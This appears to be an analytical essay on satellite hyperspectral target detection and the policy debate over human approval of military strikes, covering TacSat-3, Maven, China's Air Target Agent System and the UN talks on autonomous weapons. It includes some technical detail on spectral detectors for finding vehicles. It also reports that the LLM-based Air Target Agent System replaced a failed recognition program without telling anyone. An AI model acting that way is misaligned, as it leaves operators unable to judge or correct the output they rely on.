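The background statistics can come from a sample of pixels. A few thousand may be enough for 144 bands, as long as they represent the scene. Dropping bands helps even more, because the covariance matrix grows with the square of their number, so going from 210 bands to 144 cuts it by more than half. In calculations for a related family of detectors, Manolakis and colleagues found that each added band improved detection less once there were many. A designer can therefore probably drop some bands with little loss in detection, but risks losing the one that separates a particular paint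 from grass.

The matched filter needs very little computation to score a pixel. Once the software has prepared the filter for a scene, each pixel takes one multiplication per band, or 272 for a sensor like the one on the landmine drone. ACE and RX also need the pixel's own distance from the background, which takes about 74,000 multiplications if the software computes it directly and about half that with a shortcut. The small network of Lekhak and colleagues needs about 43,000. A small neural network that looks at one pixel at a time therefore does not necessarily need more computation than a classical detector.

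The larger designs need greater reductions in computation. Shen and colleagues cut their diffusion process from 500 steps to 5 with almost no loss of accuracy. This reduced the time per image from between 1.7 and 4.9 seconds to under 0.4 seconds, but they measured those times on a desktop graphics card with images of at most 10,000 pixels. Constrained energy minimisation took less than a tenth of a second. The times also exclude training, which for this design takes 200 passes over examples made from the image to be searched. A satellite would have to do that training in orbit or use a network trained on earlier scenes, which is a different and less tested method. Gong and colleagues' design has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its 50 rounds of retraining change only the small module and the classifier.

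Sending down only the alerts also makes them harder to judge. An analyst on the ground needs the full image to lower the threshold, try another signature or recompute the background without the car park. An analyst who receives only a list of positions and scores can't do any of this unless the satellite has kept the image and can still send it.

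## The satellites and military systems that exist or have been proposed

The US military tested target detection in orbit with TacSat-3, an experimental satellite it launched in May 2009. An onboard processor searched hyperspectral images for targets and could send the results straight to troops, mostly as text. Few later hyperspectral satellites have such a well-documented military purpose. China describes its recent ones as civilian, and American intelligence is still assessing what commercial companies can offer. AI targeting is more advanced with ordinary photographs and video, and those systems suggest how an armed force would use a list of spectral alerts.

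### TacSat-3

The satellite's sensor, ARTEMIS, measured light from 0.4 to 2.5 micrometres in more than 400 bands, nearly twice as many as Hyperion had. These figures come from *TacSat-3 (Tactical Satellite-3)*, an entry in eoPortal's online directory of Earth observation missions. The military did not publish the pixel size, but we can roughly estimate the finest detail the sensor could record from the telescope's width, 35 cm, and the satellite's altitude, about 425 km. Light spreads slightly as it passes through an opening, and longer wavelengths spread more. For this telescope, the blur would have covered about 0.8 m of ground in green light and about 3.7 m at the longest wavelengths ARTEMIS measured. At those longest wavelengths, a tank's hull would have been about two resolvable spots long at best.

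A separate black-and-white camera used the same telescope, so an analyst could compare a spectral alert with a sharper picture of the same place if both reached the ground.

*Tactical Satellite-3 Mission Overview and Initial Lessons Learned* (Straight, 2013) is the Air Force Research Laboratory's own account of the mission. It mentions two ways to search an image, anomaly detection and matching pixels to known spectra, but does not give the formulas the satellite's software used. The onboard processor had 16 GB of storage and could accept new programs. It turned each data cube into a short report, with some imagery if the radio link could carry it. Text reports could go out over ordinary UHF radio, and troops had far more UHF receivers than receivers for the satellite's fast data link.

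Kleiman reported in *TacSat-3 to demonstrate rapid delivery of imagery* that, before TacSat-3's launch, the Air Force promised to deliver processed information to the ground within ten minutes of taking an image. The formal requirement was 30 minutes, with ten as the goal. Within three weeks of launch, the satellite had taken a hyperspectral image, processed it and sent down a result during a single ten-minute pass.

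Onboard detection had worked in a demonstration two years earlier, but routine use in 2011 was slower. According to eoPortal, analysts in the United States did all the processing and then relayed the results to troops elsewhere. The satellite supplied about 100 data cubes a month, and comparing them with a catalogue of known materials took a few hours, down from a full day. Raytheon, which built the sensor, was still writing software that would let the satellite do a limited amount of the analysis itself.

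People also had to plan where the satellite should look. Straight reports that this took up to two people's time, much more than the team had expected. Calibration took three months instead of six weeks, partly because of bad weather over the test sites and partly because a flaw in the thermal design made the sensor hard to focus. The satellite's orbit, tilted 40 degrees to the equator, also limited where it could look. It passed over Iraq and much of Afghanistan but never came near Moscow.

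It is hard to tell how well TacSat-3 detected military targets. Edwards Air Force Base's *Satellites data collection will support warfighter* quotes Thom Davis, the programme manager, as claiming before launch that the sensor worked by "seeing through camouflage and foliage". The sensor could do that only if some light got through, though he may have meant that it could recognise the netting itself. eoPortal credits the satellite with detecting camouflage, locating certain crops and supporting combat operations. Straight describes the mission as a success but gives no detection probability or false-alarm rate. The laboratory handed the satellite over to Air Force Space Command in June 2010, and it burned up on re-entry in April 2012.

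### Commercial images for American intelligence

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs American spy satellites, announced study contracts for commercial hyperspectral imagery in March 2023 with BlackSky, HyperSat, Orbital Sidekick, Pixxel, Planet and Xplore (NRO, 2023). SpaceNews reported that the NRO would first examine each company's technical abilities, business plan and cybersecurity, and buy data for demonstrations later. Companies that had no working satellites yet would supply models and simulations.

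Pixxel, an Indian startup, won another award in May 2026. Intelligence Community News' *NRO awards SCE contracts* describes the purpose broadly, as support for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. An NRO official quoted in Breaking Defense's *NRO awards three new contracts for commercial satellite data* (2026) expected more modelling and simulation first, then data from orbit. These contracts are good evidence that the NRO is interested in hyperspectral data, but not that it uses the data to find vehicles.

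Some proposed uses are at an even earlier stage. Via Satellite (2026) reported in its June/July issue that developers had "begun discussing" hyperspectral detection of ships that change names and flags to evade sanctions. The idea may appeal partly because a ship's paint stays the same when its owner registers it under a new name. Kuva Space, a Finnish company, plans a constellation of small hyperspectral satellites that would photograph the same places several times a day, and lists defence among the fields it hopes to serve with AI. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA selects Kuva Space for commercial hyperspectral satellite data program* reports that the company can now compete for NASA contracts, but those are for civilian science.

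### India and China

India's space agency launched the HySIS satellite in November 2018, mainly for farming, forestry and studying coasts. The armed forces can reportedly also use its data. Its pixels are 30 m wide, and a tank can fill less than 3% of one, so HySIS is better suited to finding large areas of disturbed soil or unusual vegetation than to finding single vehicles.

China launched Yaogan-47 in December 2025. Its main instrument is a high-resolution hyperspectral sensor from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Xi'an. Its official uses are civilian, including land surveys, crop forecasts and disaster prevention. Western analysts generally infer that the Yaogan series is largely military, but that does not show what this satellite is for. The Star's *Could China’s Yaogan-47 satellite have a lens as wide as the Hubble* makes the general point that hyperspectral sensors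 can help find camouflaged targets.

The article does not give Yaogan-47's band count or pixel size. It cites a Chinese report that the telescope could be about 2 m across, which the journalists could not verify. They note that the rocket can lift only about four tonnes, while the Hubble telescope, which has a mirror of similar size, weighs about eleven.

If the 2 m figure for the telescope is right, Shaw and Burke's formula implies that its pixels could be about a third as wide as TacSat-3's with the same signal-to-noise ratio, speed and number of bands. That would help a great deal in finding vehicles. Researchers at the Xi'an institute have published work on using large AI models to identify materials in hyperspectral data, but there is no public information on whether any such model runs on Yaogan-47 or is used on its images.

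Wuhan University's two new satellites are harder to classify. They went into orbit on 5 August 2026 as part of a planned constellation called Oriental Smart Eye. Wuhan University (2026) calls them hyperspectral and reports that they have 22 bands, 5 m pixels and a 300 km swath. The university says they are for environmental and land monitoring and mentions no military use.

Twenty-two bands is few for a hyperspectral sensor, and by ordinary usage the Chinese pair are closer to multispectral. EarthDaily, which also supplies the NRO, has satellites with the same number of bands, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NRO selects EarthDaily for commercial multispectral Earth observation support* calls them multispectral. The Chinese pair would meet the loosest definition of hyperspectral that Pabich mentions if their bands are adjacent, but whether they are is unclear from the university's announcement.

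Having only 22 bands helps make 5 m pixels possible, and a tank can fill up to about 70% of one. The background would also be easier to describe, because its covariance matrix would have 253 distinct entries instead of the 10,440 for 144 bands. However, fewer bands provide fewer ways to distinguish paint from grass. With ACE, the average score of pure background would be 1/22 instead of 1/144, so ordinary ground would resemble the target more often by chance.

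### The CHROMA experiment

In an experiment called CHROMA, from 4 to 19 September 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory collected new labelled examples for training detectors. The experiment was part of a larger exercise that the Rochester Institute of Technology led at the Tait Preserve, a nature reserve in Penfield, New York.

According to the U.S. Department of War, the researchers set out painted metal panels and samples of rock and minerals. Satellites, aeroplanes, drones and ground instruments then measured them at nearly the same time. Because the researchers know what each panel is made of and where it lay, they can check whether software finds it. Using several platforms should also help with mixed pixels, because a panel that fills only a fraction of a pixel in a satellite image may fill many pixels in a drone image. The drone data can then show what the satellite pixel contained.

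Katarina Doctor, who leads the project, said the team changed the targets methodically to learn how a signature varies with material, weather and sensor. Many training sets lack that variety, and CHROMA supplies only part of it. A clean panel at a known spot is easier to study than a muddy lorry under a tree, and an inland reserve has no ocean swell or salt spray.

CHROMA's stated purpose is partly civilian, such as detecting hazardous materials and worn infrastructure, and partly naval. Doctor expects the data to help the Navy find and identify objects in crowded coastal waters. Another office in the laboratory supplied some of the panels and wants to use the results to design coatings that make American ships harder to detect. The researchers plan to share the data openly, so engineers in other countries could use them for the same purposes. CHROMA did not test a weapon or a targeting decision.

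### From detections to strikes

A brief search of news reports and web pages turned up no public case in which a hyperspectral satellite's detection led to a strike. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because an armed force may not reveal which sensor first found a target, and TacSat-3 did support combat operations of some kind. For now, the public can see how software's detections become strikes only in systems that use other imagery.

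The most important American system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video. The software company Palantir builds the current system. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks objects that its software identifies as possible targets, and lets staff move a candidate through the steps towards a strike.

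Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that computer vision had helped find targets for more than 85 American air strikes that month in Iraq and Syria. She also said that a person checked the result of every step that involved AI. Her description makes Maven a decision-support system, but it doesn't show how carefully people checked or how often the software was right.

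American use of AI has probably gone further since then. Kong (2026), in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*, mentions reports that the United States used large AI models in the 2026 Iran war at every stage from analyzing satellite images to making the final selection of strikes. How those systems work is classified, so it is unclear from the reports whether an officer chose among the software's suggestions or merely confirmed them.

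A spectral detector could feed a system like Maven with little change to the rest of the system. The detector's alerts would appear as more marks on the map, and staff or software would then look for a sharper image of the same spot.

### China's Air Target Agent System

In April 2026 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented the Air Target Agent System, software that automates more of the work of answering a request. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to plan an analysis and choose the tools for it. Kong's article, reprinted in The Star as *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance*, gives the example of a user asking for an analysis of a port. The language model splits the request into finding ships, classifying them, examining the docks and predicting traffic. It then assigns each part to a suitable program, runs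 several at once and shares results between them.

In the port test, the time for the whole analysis fell about 42%, from 342 seconds to 198, and the share of tasks that succeeded rose from 70% to 90%. The article does not define success, which may mean only that the software finished the job, so the success rate should not be read as a detection probability. Researchers would have to check the system's results against known ships to tell whether the faster answers were also correct.

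During the tests, a target-recognition program failed because other work was occupying the graphics processors. The system diagnosed the fault and switched to another recognition program without asking anyone. This is convenient, but it matters for human oversight because two recognition programs can make different mistakes. An officer who had learned how far to trust the first program would need to be told about the change, because he or she wouldn't be able to tell from a list of ships which program had produced it.

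The researchers published their paper in the journal of a Chinese military university. The system can combine satellite data with information from drones, security cameras and people on the ground. The published test used satellite images of a port and involved no strike. In the coverage, "without human intervention" refers to the analysis. If someone added a hyperspectral detector to the system's tools, the language model might choose when to run it, and perhaps which signature to search for, before a person saw any result.

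### Chang Guang's model and the satellite in Iran

Chang Guang Satellite Technology runs Jilin-1, China's largest commercial group of Earth observation satellites. The company's scientists trained an AI model called CGEarthEye on more than 15 million Jilin-1 images, in which each pixel covers less than a metre of ground from side to side. *CGEarthEye* (2025), the paper that describes the model, reports leading results on ten test datasets.

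The scientists first trained a large network on images without labels, then left it unchanged and trained smaller parts for four tasks: classifying scenes, finding objects, outlining areas and spotting changes between two dates. The pixels are small enough to show the shapes of aircraft and ships, so this method differs from searching for a material in a spectrum. But it reduces the need for labelled examples, a need that hyperspectral researchers share.

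In a stock exchange filing, the company described its technology as part of "building a global database of key military targets", according to Mint's *Nvidia chips trained AI for Iranian-owned Chinese satellite that targeted US bases*, which draws on a report by the broadcaster CNBC.

The reports about Iran concern one satellite, TEE-01B. Chang Guang built it for the Beijing company The Earth Eye, and Kharon notes that the Chinese authorities described it as a satellite for land surveys, disaster monitoring and mapping. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that, according to leaked Iranian military documents, Iran's Revolutionary Guard acquired the satellite in late 2024 and used it to watch American bases, including Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, before and after Iranian attacks in March 2026. A former CIA analyst quoted in China in Space's *Iran Allegedly Using Chinese Satellite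 Images, Surprising U.S. Space Force* suggested that one reason to control such a satellite from stations outside Iran is that an enemy can easily hit ground stations inside the country.

The U.S. government acted on similar claims in May. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the U.S. Department of State accuses The Earth Eye of giving satellite images to Iran, and Chang Guang of photographing American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests. The fact sheet includes no images or documents to support this. China's foreign ministry said reports linking Chinese commercial satellites to Iranian strikes were untrue, and Chang Guang did not answer requests for comment, Business Today reported.

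The evidence that AI helped choose these targets is much weaker than the evidence that Iran had the images. Some headlines describe CGEarthEye as the satellite's AI, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* says that CGEarthEye does not run on satellites and that CNBC did not show that the satellite used any AI. CNBC said it was unclear whether anyone had used the model on the images from before and after the March attacks. An Iranian officer could have found a large, well-known air base and counted the aircraft on it without AI.

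MizarVision, a Chinese firm that analyses satellite images, claimed to use AI. In posts from March 2026, it said it had tracked American bombers flying from a British base, and it published maps of what it said were American military aircraft in Saudi Arabia. The Wall Street Journal could not verify these claims, according to a version of its article in To Vima. The source of the images is also unclear. The American company Planet told reporters that they did not come from its satellites. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an anonymous person in China's defence industry said MizarVision used AI to analyse publicly available Western images. The article also quotes an unconfirmed view that the firm buys many images from satellite operators such as Jilin-1.

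The State Department's charge against MizarVision is narrower than its charges against the other two Chinese companies. The department sanctioned the firm for assisting Iran, but the only act it describes is publishing images of American military activity. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* calls the accusations vague. It suggests that the United States may have objected to MizarVision and Chang Guang sharing images of the region after American companies had stopped doing so at their government's request. A Space Review commentary asserts that Iran used commercial images to guide missiles and drones to their targets, but it does not separate MizarVision's posts from other sources. The posts were public, so Iranian officers could have read them, but that alone does not show that they used them to plan an attack.

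### What people are known to do in each system

| System | Imagery | Software's part | Documented human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| TacSat-3 | Hyperspectral satellite, 400+ bands, pixel size unpublished | Searched for targets on board in tests | Staff chose where to look; by 2011 analysts in the US did the analysis |
| HySIS | Hyperspectral satellite, 30 m pixels | No military use of AI documented | None documented for targeting |
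| Yaogan-47 | Hyperspectral satellite, bands and pixel size unpublished | Not public | Not public |
| Oriental Smart Eye pair | Satellites with 22 bands, 5 m pixels | No military use documented | None documented for targeting |
| CHROMA | Hyperspectral data from satellites, aircraft and drones | Learns to separate materials in mixed pixels | Researchers placed and measured the targets |
| Maven Smart System | Satellite images, drone video and other intelligence | Marks possible targets and helps staff process them | A person checks each step that involves AI, by Moore's 2024 account |
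| Air Target Agent System | Satellite images of a port | Plans and runs the analysis, replaces failed tools | A user makes the request |
| CGEarthEye | Satellite photographs, pixels under 1 m | Finds objects and changes | None documented for targeting |
| TEE-01B | Satellite photographs | No use of AI established | Revolutionary Guard commanders chose what to photograph, by the leaked documents |
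| MizarVision | Satellite images of disputed origin | Tracks aircraft, by the company's claim | Not public |

Maven is the only system in the table for which an official has publicly described people checking the software's work before a strike. Her statement covers one command in early 2024 and does not include how long the checks took or how often people rejected the software's proposals.

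## The case for human approval of every strike

Schuyler Moore described people at Central Command routinely checking the software's work. Supporters of human approval want to make that check a rule, so that no weapon strikes until a person has considered the particular target and agreed to attack it. Most of their arguments would still apply even if a detector were right more often than a tired analyst.

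Few governments or large organisations ask for human approval of every strike, although their public statements often sound as if they do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the rules of war, has long urged states never to leave life-and-death decisions to machines, as ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) reports. The ICRC's detailed proposals would nevertheless allow a weapon to select some of its own targets. Statements and proposals differ partly because there are several arguments for human approval, and they support different rules.

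### What the sensor does not record

A spectral alert shows that certain pixels resemble a certain paint, but an officer needs to know much more to decide on an attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The UN human rights office has raised concerns about whether machines can make such complex assessments.

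If a tank is parked beside a clinic, a better sensor could identify the tank with more certainty and might even count the people nearby. But it could not measure how much the tank matters to that week's fighting, which the officer has to weigh against the likely harm to patients. An engineer could assign numbers to the tank's importance and the harm in advance, but would then be making the judgement without knowing about the clinic.

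Circumstances can also change between detection and strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying ordinary passengers. A hyperspectral image of the bus would look much the same on both trips. People are even harder to assess, because a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

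A tank, by contrast, is a military objective "by nature", meaning that it is military because of what it is, not how someone is using it. The ICRC puts missiles, military radars and warships in the same group. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack such objects, within limits, because a civilian is much less likely to be using one when the weapon arrives. The context argument is therefore strongest for buses, buildings and people, and weakest for a tank in an empty desert. It also depends on the approving officer having the context, and an officer who sees only a highlighted pixel does not know about the clinic either.

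The timing of human judgement also matters. In a debate among government experts on autonomous weapons, Norway's delegation pointed out that attackers have a duty of constant care and must reassess as circumstances change (*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, UN, 2026, automatic transcript). Norway argued that a judgement made before someone switches the weapon on may be enough, but will not always be.

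### The decision to kill

According to the dignity argument, a machine should not be allowed to kill even if it has all the relevant context. On this view, a life may be taken only if a person makes that decision and has to live with it. Software can calculate that a target meets its conditions, but it does not understand death and cannot hold back out of mercy. It treats the victim as an item that fits a description. Better accuracy does not answer this argument, because the objection is to how the decision is made.

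Campaigners and some diplomats use similar language. A speaker for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, an international coalition of civil society groups, asked UN delegates to "reject the automation of killing" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Panama's delegation told the expert group that states must stop any attempt to cross "a dangerous moral red line".

The argument applies most easily to weapons that recognise people. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit any autonomous weapon that a person can trigger by presence, proximity or contact. The ban would also cover weapons whose "target profile", the description they compare with sensor data, represents people.

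Tanks are a more awkward case because they usually have a crew of three or four, and a weapon that identifies a tank by its paint still kills the people inside. If a machine must never make the decision to kill, an attack on a crewed tank needs a person's approval as much as an attack on the same crew on foot. The ICRC's distinction between people and military objects makes better sense as a judgement about the risk of hitting someone the law protects.

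The direct reply to the dignity argument is that armies have always killed people whom nobody considered individually. A gunner who shells a wood does not think about each soldier in it, and neither does an officer who approves a strike on a highlighted pixel think about each member of the tank's crew. The crew could not tell whether a person or a machine had made the decision. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer bystanders, requiring human approval would mean that more bystanders died so that a person could decide.

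A defender can answer that the gunner chose that wood at that moment, and that the gunner can be asked why. But the defender then concedes that a person need only approve each attack, not each death. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a valley for an hour has also chosen a place and a time. It is hard to work out from the idea of dignity alone how small the valley and how short the hour would have to be, and most of the practical disagreement is about those limits.

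### When every copy makes the same mistake

If one officer mistakes a tractor for a tank, the officer at the next post may not, but copies of a detector all make the same mistakes. If haze shifts the spectrum of farm machinery towards the tank paint signature in the spectral library, every weapon using that signature may attack tractors before anyone has looked at the first wreck.

Suppose 100 drones a day attack vehicles, and on average one attack in ten hits the wrong thing. If the errors are independent, about ten attacks go wrong on a typical day, and more than 20 go wrong on fewer than one day in a thousand. Now suppose all the drones use the same detector, and it is always right on nine days out of ten and always wrong on the tenth. The average is still one in ten, but on the bad day all 100 attacks hit the wrong thing. A real detector is unlikely to fail so neatly, but the example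 shows how an average error rate can hide the risk of many wrong attacks on the same day. It also shows why someone who approves attacks one at a time, and receives reports on the earlier ones, might stop after the first few.

Human approval also limits the pace of strikes. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025. Even 200,000 would be about 245 a day. The detections came from unspecified sensors, and not all of them led to strikes. If a person must approve each strike, an armed force can strike only as fast as its staff can work. Critics see this limit as a drawback, but for some supporters it is one of the reasons to require approval.

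In the UN talks, this argument appears as a proposed limit on how many times a weapon may attack by itself. Norway wanted a cap on engagements before people have to reauthorise the weapon, and the ICRC, Ireland, Portugal, Egypt and Nigeria also wanted the text to mention the number of engagements. A cap of one would amount to human approval of every strike, but the measures under discussion did not set a number, and Denmark welcomed the deletion of the reference to the number of engagements. A higher cap would do less to limit mistakes shared by many weapons, since 100 drones allowed three attacks each could make 300 before anyone had to reauthorise them.

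### A rule that is hard to bend

The rule that a person must approve each strike is short, and an armed force can check its own compliance by recording who approved each strike and when. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group, instead calls for a more flexible standard, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Two armed forces could do very different things and both claim to meet it.

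The drafting gives some support to the worry about erosion. Almost every speaker, whether representing an organisation or a government, had a phrase to defend. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that states had dropped wording on making the weapons' effects predictable, traceable and explainable. The July draft included similar wording again, but it no longer contained the restriction to military objectives by nature.

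At the group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates argued over whether to replace "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel favoured the change because the old order might suggest that people had to control the weapon continuously. Pakistan feared that "control", once separated from "human", might include a machine's control over itself. Pakistan also objected to wording under which people could exercise control "provided they determine" that an attack would be lawful. Its delegate argued that a government could meet this requirement by making the determination in good faith beforehand, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Ukraine warned that some actors could exploit the lack of a definition of control.

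A fixed rule also has loopholes, starting with what counts as one strike. Many drones in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones. If a pilot picked the vehicle first, most people would probably say that a person approved the strike. If the software can switch to another vehicle on the way, it is less clear that a person did. Air defence would probably need an exception because, as Singapore's delegation noted, a person may have only seconds to react to incoming threats. Governments could then argue about how far the exception extends.

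Outsiders would also struggle to verify the rule, because the armed force that made the strikes would hold the records. In Zaporizhzhia, the investigators had to infer from a missing antenna that the Russian drone had guided itself. A fixed rule is easier to check from inside an armed force, but this advantage is much smaller for everyone else.

### Who asks for approval, and who asks for control

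Most organisations that campaign on autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but it usually means that the people using a weapon understand how it works, can predict and limit its effects, and can answer for the result. Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with such control, and that a working understanding of the system is a key part of it. Human Rights Watch wants an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, and cares more about the substance than the exact term.

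The campaign's main demands are a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and regulation of the rest. The ICRC similarly wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to limit others by target, duration, area and scale of use. Cordula Droege, an ICRC official, said in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* that the aim is "not about banning all autonomous weapon systems".

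The ICRC told delegates in the expert group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This standard does not require a person to approve each strike. Suppose a hyperspectral image showed a possible tank in an empty valley, and a commander sent an autonomous drone to search the valley for an hour and attack any tank it found. The ICRC's proposals might allow this if the commander could predict and limit the effects, but they would not allow the same drone to target soldiers.

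UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric have jointly called for binding rules on autonomous weapons, most recently in August 2026. Guterres wants both prohibitions and restrictions. Austria insists that people "must always remain in control" of such weapons. Norway and Pakistan want people to be able to act on their judgements while a weapon operates, but both supported wording that rules out any requirement of constant direct control. China calls human control a core element but also rejects a requirement of constant control.

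The main treaty proposals come closest to requiring human approval of every strike with their ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under that ban, a person would have to choose the target of any strike aimed at people. For strikes on tanks, the proposals call for human control but not necessarily for approval of each one.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

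In 2023 the parties asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft ready for negotiation. Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, welcomed the declaration in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, but thought it "bordering on likely" that Russia, the United States or others would block treaty negotiations or insist on something weaker.

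The group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. The text includes a working definition, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control.

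The definition matters for a weapon that searches for a material. In the UN transcript of the last day, In den Bosch explained that it excludes weapons that attack a specific group of targets military staff have picked out, such as a particular formation. It includes weapons that select on their own which objects in a category to attack. If an officer selects six vehicles at a crossroads, the definition would exclude a weapon that can attack only those six, but include one that can attack any vehicle in the valley with a certain paint.

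Support for a treaty grew in the UN General Assembly. A 2025 resolution asked the convention's parties to complete the draft "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which includes every UN member, backed a resolution in October 2026 calling for states to negotiate an instrument. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind the parties.

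The parties met for their review conference from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

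Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a two-year mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Stop Killer Robots lamenting a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions seem fair, since the parties have agreed for the first time to work out an instrument, though a state that opposes a treaty can still block one in 2028.

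### When a signature is not enough

Some supporters of human control think a rule requiring approval could make matters worse if officers approve whatever the software proposes. In its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the group Article 36 backed draft wording that treated a weapon as autonomous if it needed "only nominal human input after activation". It added that states must not permit any weapon or practice that lacks meaningful human control. Bangladesh and Nigeria similarly warned in 2026 against human involvement that is merely procedural or nominal.

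The word "practice" matters because it could cover an officer who approves a computer-generated list without enough information to question it. The dignity argument also counts against such approval, because a hurried click hardly meets its requirement that a person consider the decision to kill.

This stricter view also covers decision-support systems, since software that ranks targets has already narrowed the officer's choice. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports linking military AI more broadly to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza. But the expert group's 2024 draft excluded autonomous systems that are not weapons, and the new mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons. Any resulting treaty would probably not cover a satellite's detection software or the list made from its alerts if an officer still gave the order to strike.

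The General Assembly has taken up these wider uses separately. In late 2025, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, it voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those that voted against. The Assembly also demanded, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against that resolution.

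## The case for human control of the system instead of each strike

Opponents of an approval rule mostly want the human decision to come earlier, and few people argue openly for weapons that nobody controls. Some think people judge better before launch, while they can still choose where a weapon goes and what it may attack. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, expects that machines could one day tell soldiers from civilians better than tired or frightened people can. Defence officials tend to worry more about an enemy that does not wait for approval. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. The Pentagon has included early human judgement in its rules and the fear of faster enemies in its doctrine, but it still insists that commanders are in charge of every decision.

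### Judgement before launch

A commander who sends an autonomous drone to hunt tanks decides which area it may search, for how long, what it may attack and how many missiles it carries. Months earlier, engineers decided how closely an object must match a tank before the software treats it as one. Supporters of system control think these decisions can prevent more mistakes than having a person approve each strike.

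Suppose $N$ civilian vehicles pass through the area during the search, and the software mistakes each one for a tank with probability $q$. If the drone has enough missiles, the expected number of wrong attacks is

$$E = N \times q$$

If a system has a 1% chance of wrongly attacking each vehicle it sees, it will make two wrong attacks on average when 200 vehicles are on the road. Better software that halves the chance of error would reduce that to one. A commander who waits for the night curfew, when only five vehicles are on the road, would reduce it to 0.05 with the original software. To match that by day, an officer approving each attack would have to catch 39 of every 40 mistakes.

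The weak point is $N$, the commander's guess about the next few hours. If a column of refugees enters the valley, the guess is badly wrong, and an officer who looked at each target might notice.

Testing can also reveal errors that an approving officer would miss. Someone who runs the software on thousands of images can discover that it confuses tractors with tanks in haze, which an officer could not tell from one alert. Because all copies share their mistakes, a single correction then fixes the error in every copy. Shared mistakes are therefore a reason to invest in testing as well as a reason to want approval. However, testing reveals only errors that occur in conditions the testers thought to include.

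### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central requirement of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that engineers design such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This requirement does not specify when anyone must exercise that judgment or how many attacks one judgment may cover.

The directive does not define "appropriate" either. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the Pentagon left the phrase unchanged when it revised the 2012 version, and that American diplomats had made it central to their position at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. Violations of a standard this loose are hard to prove. A defender could answer that the right level does vary, since a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles needs different supervision from a drone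 over a town.

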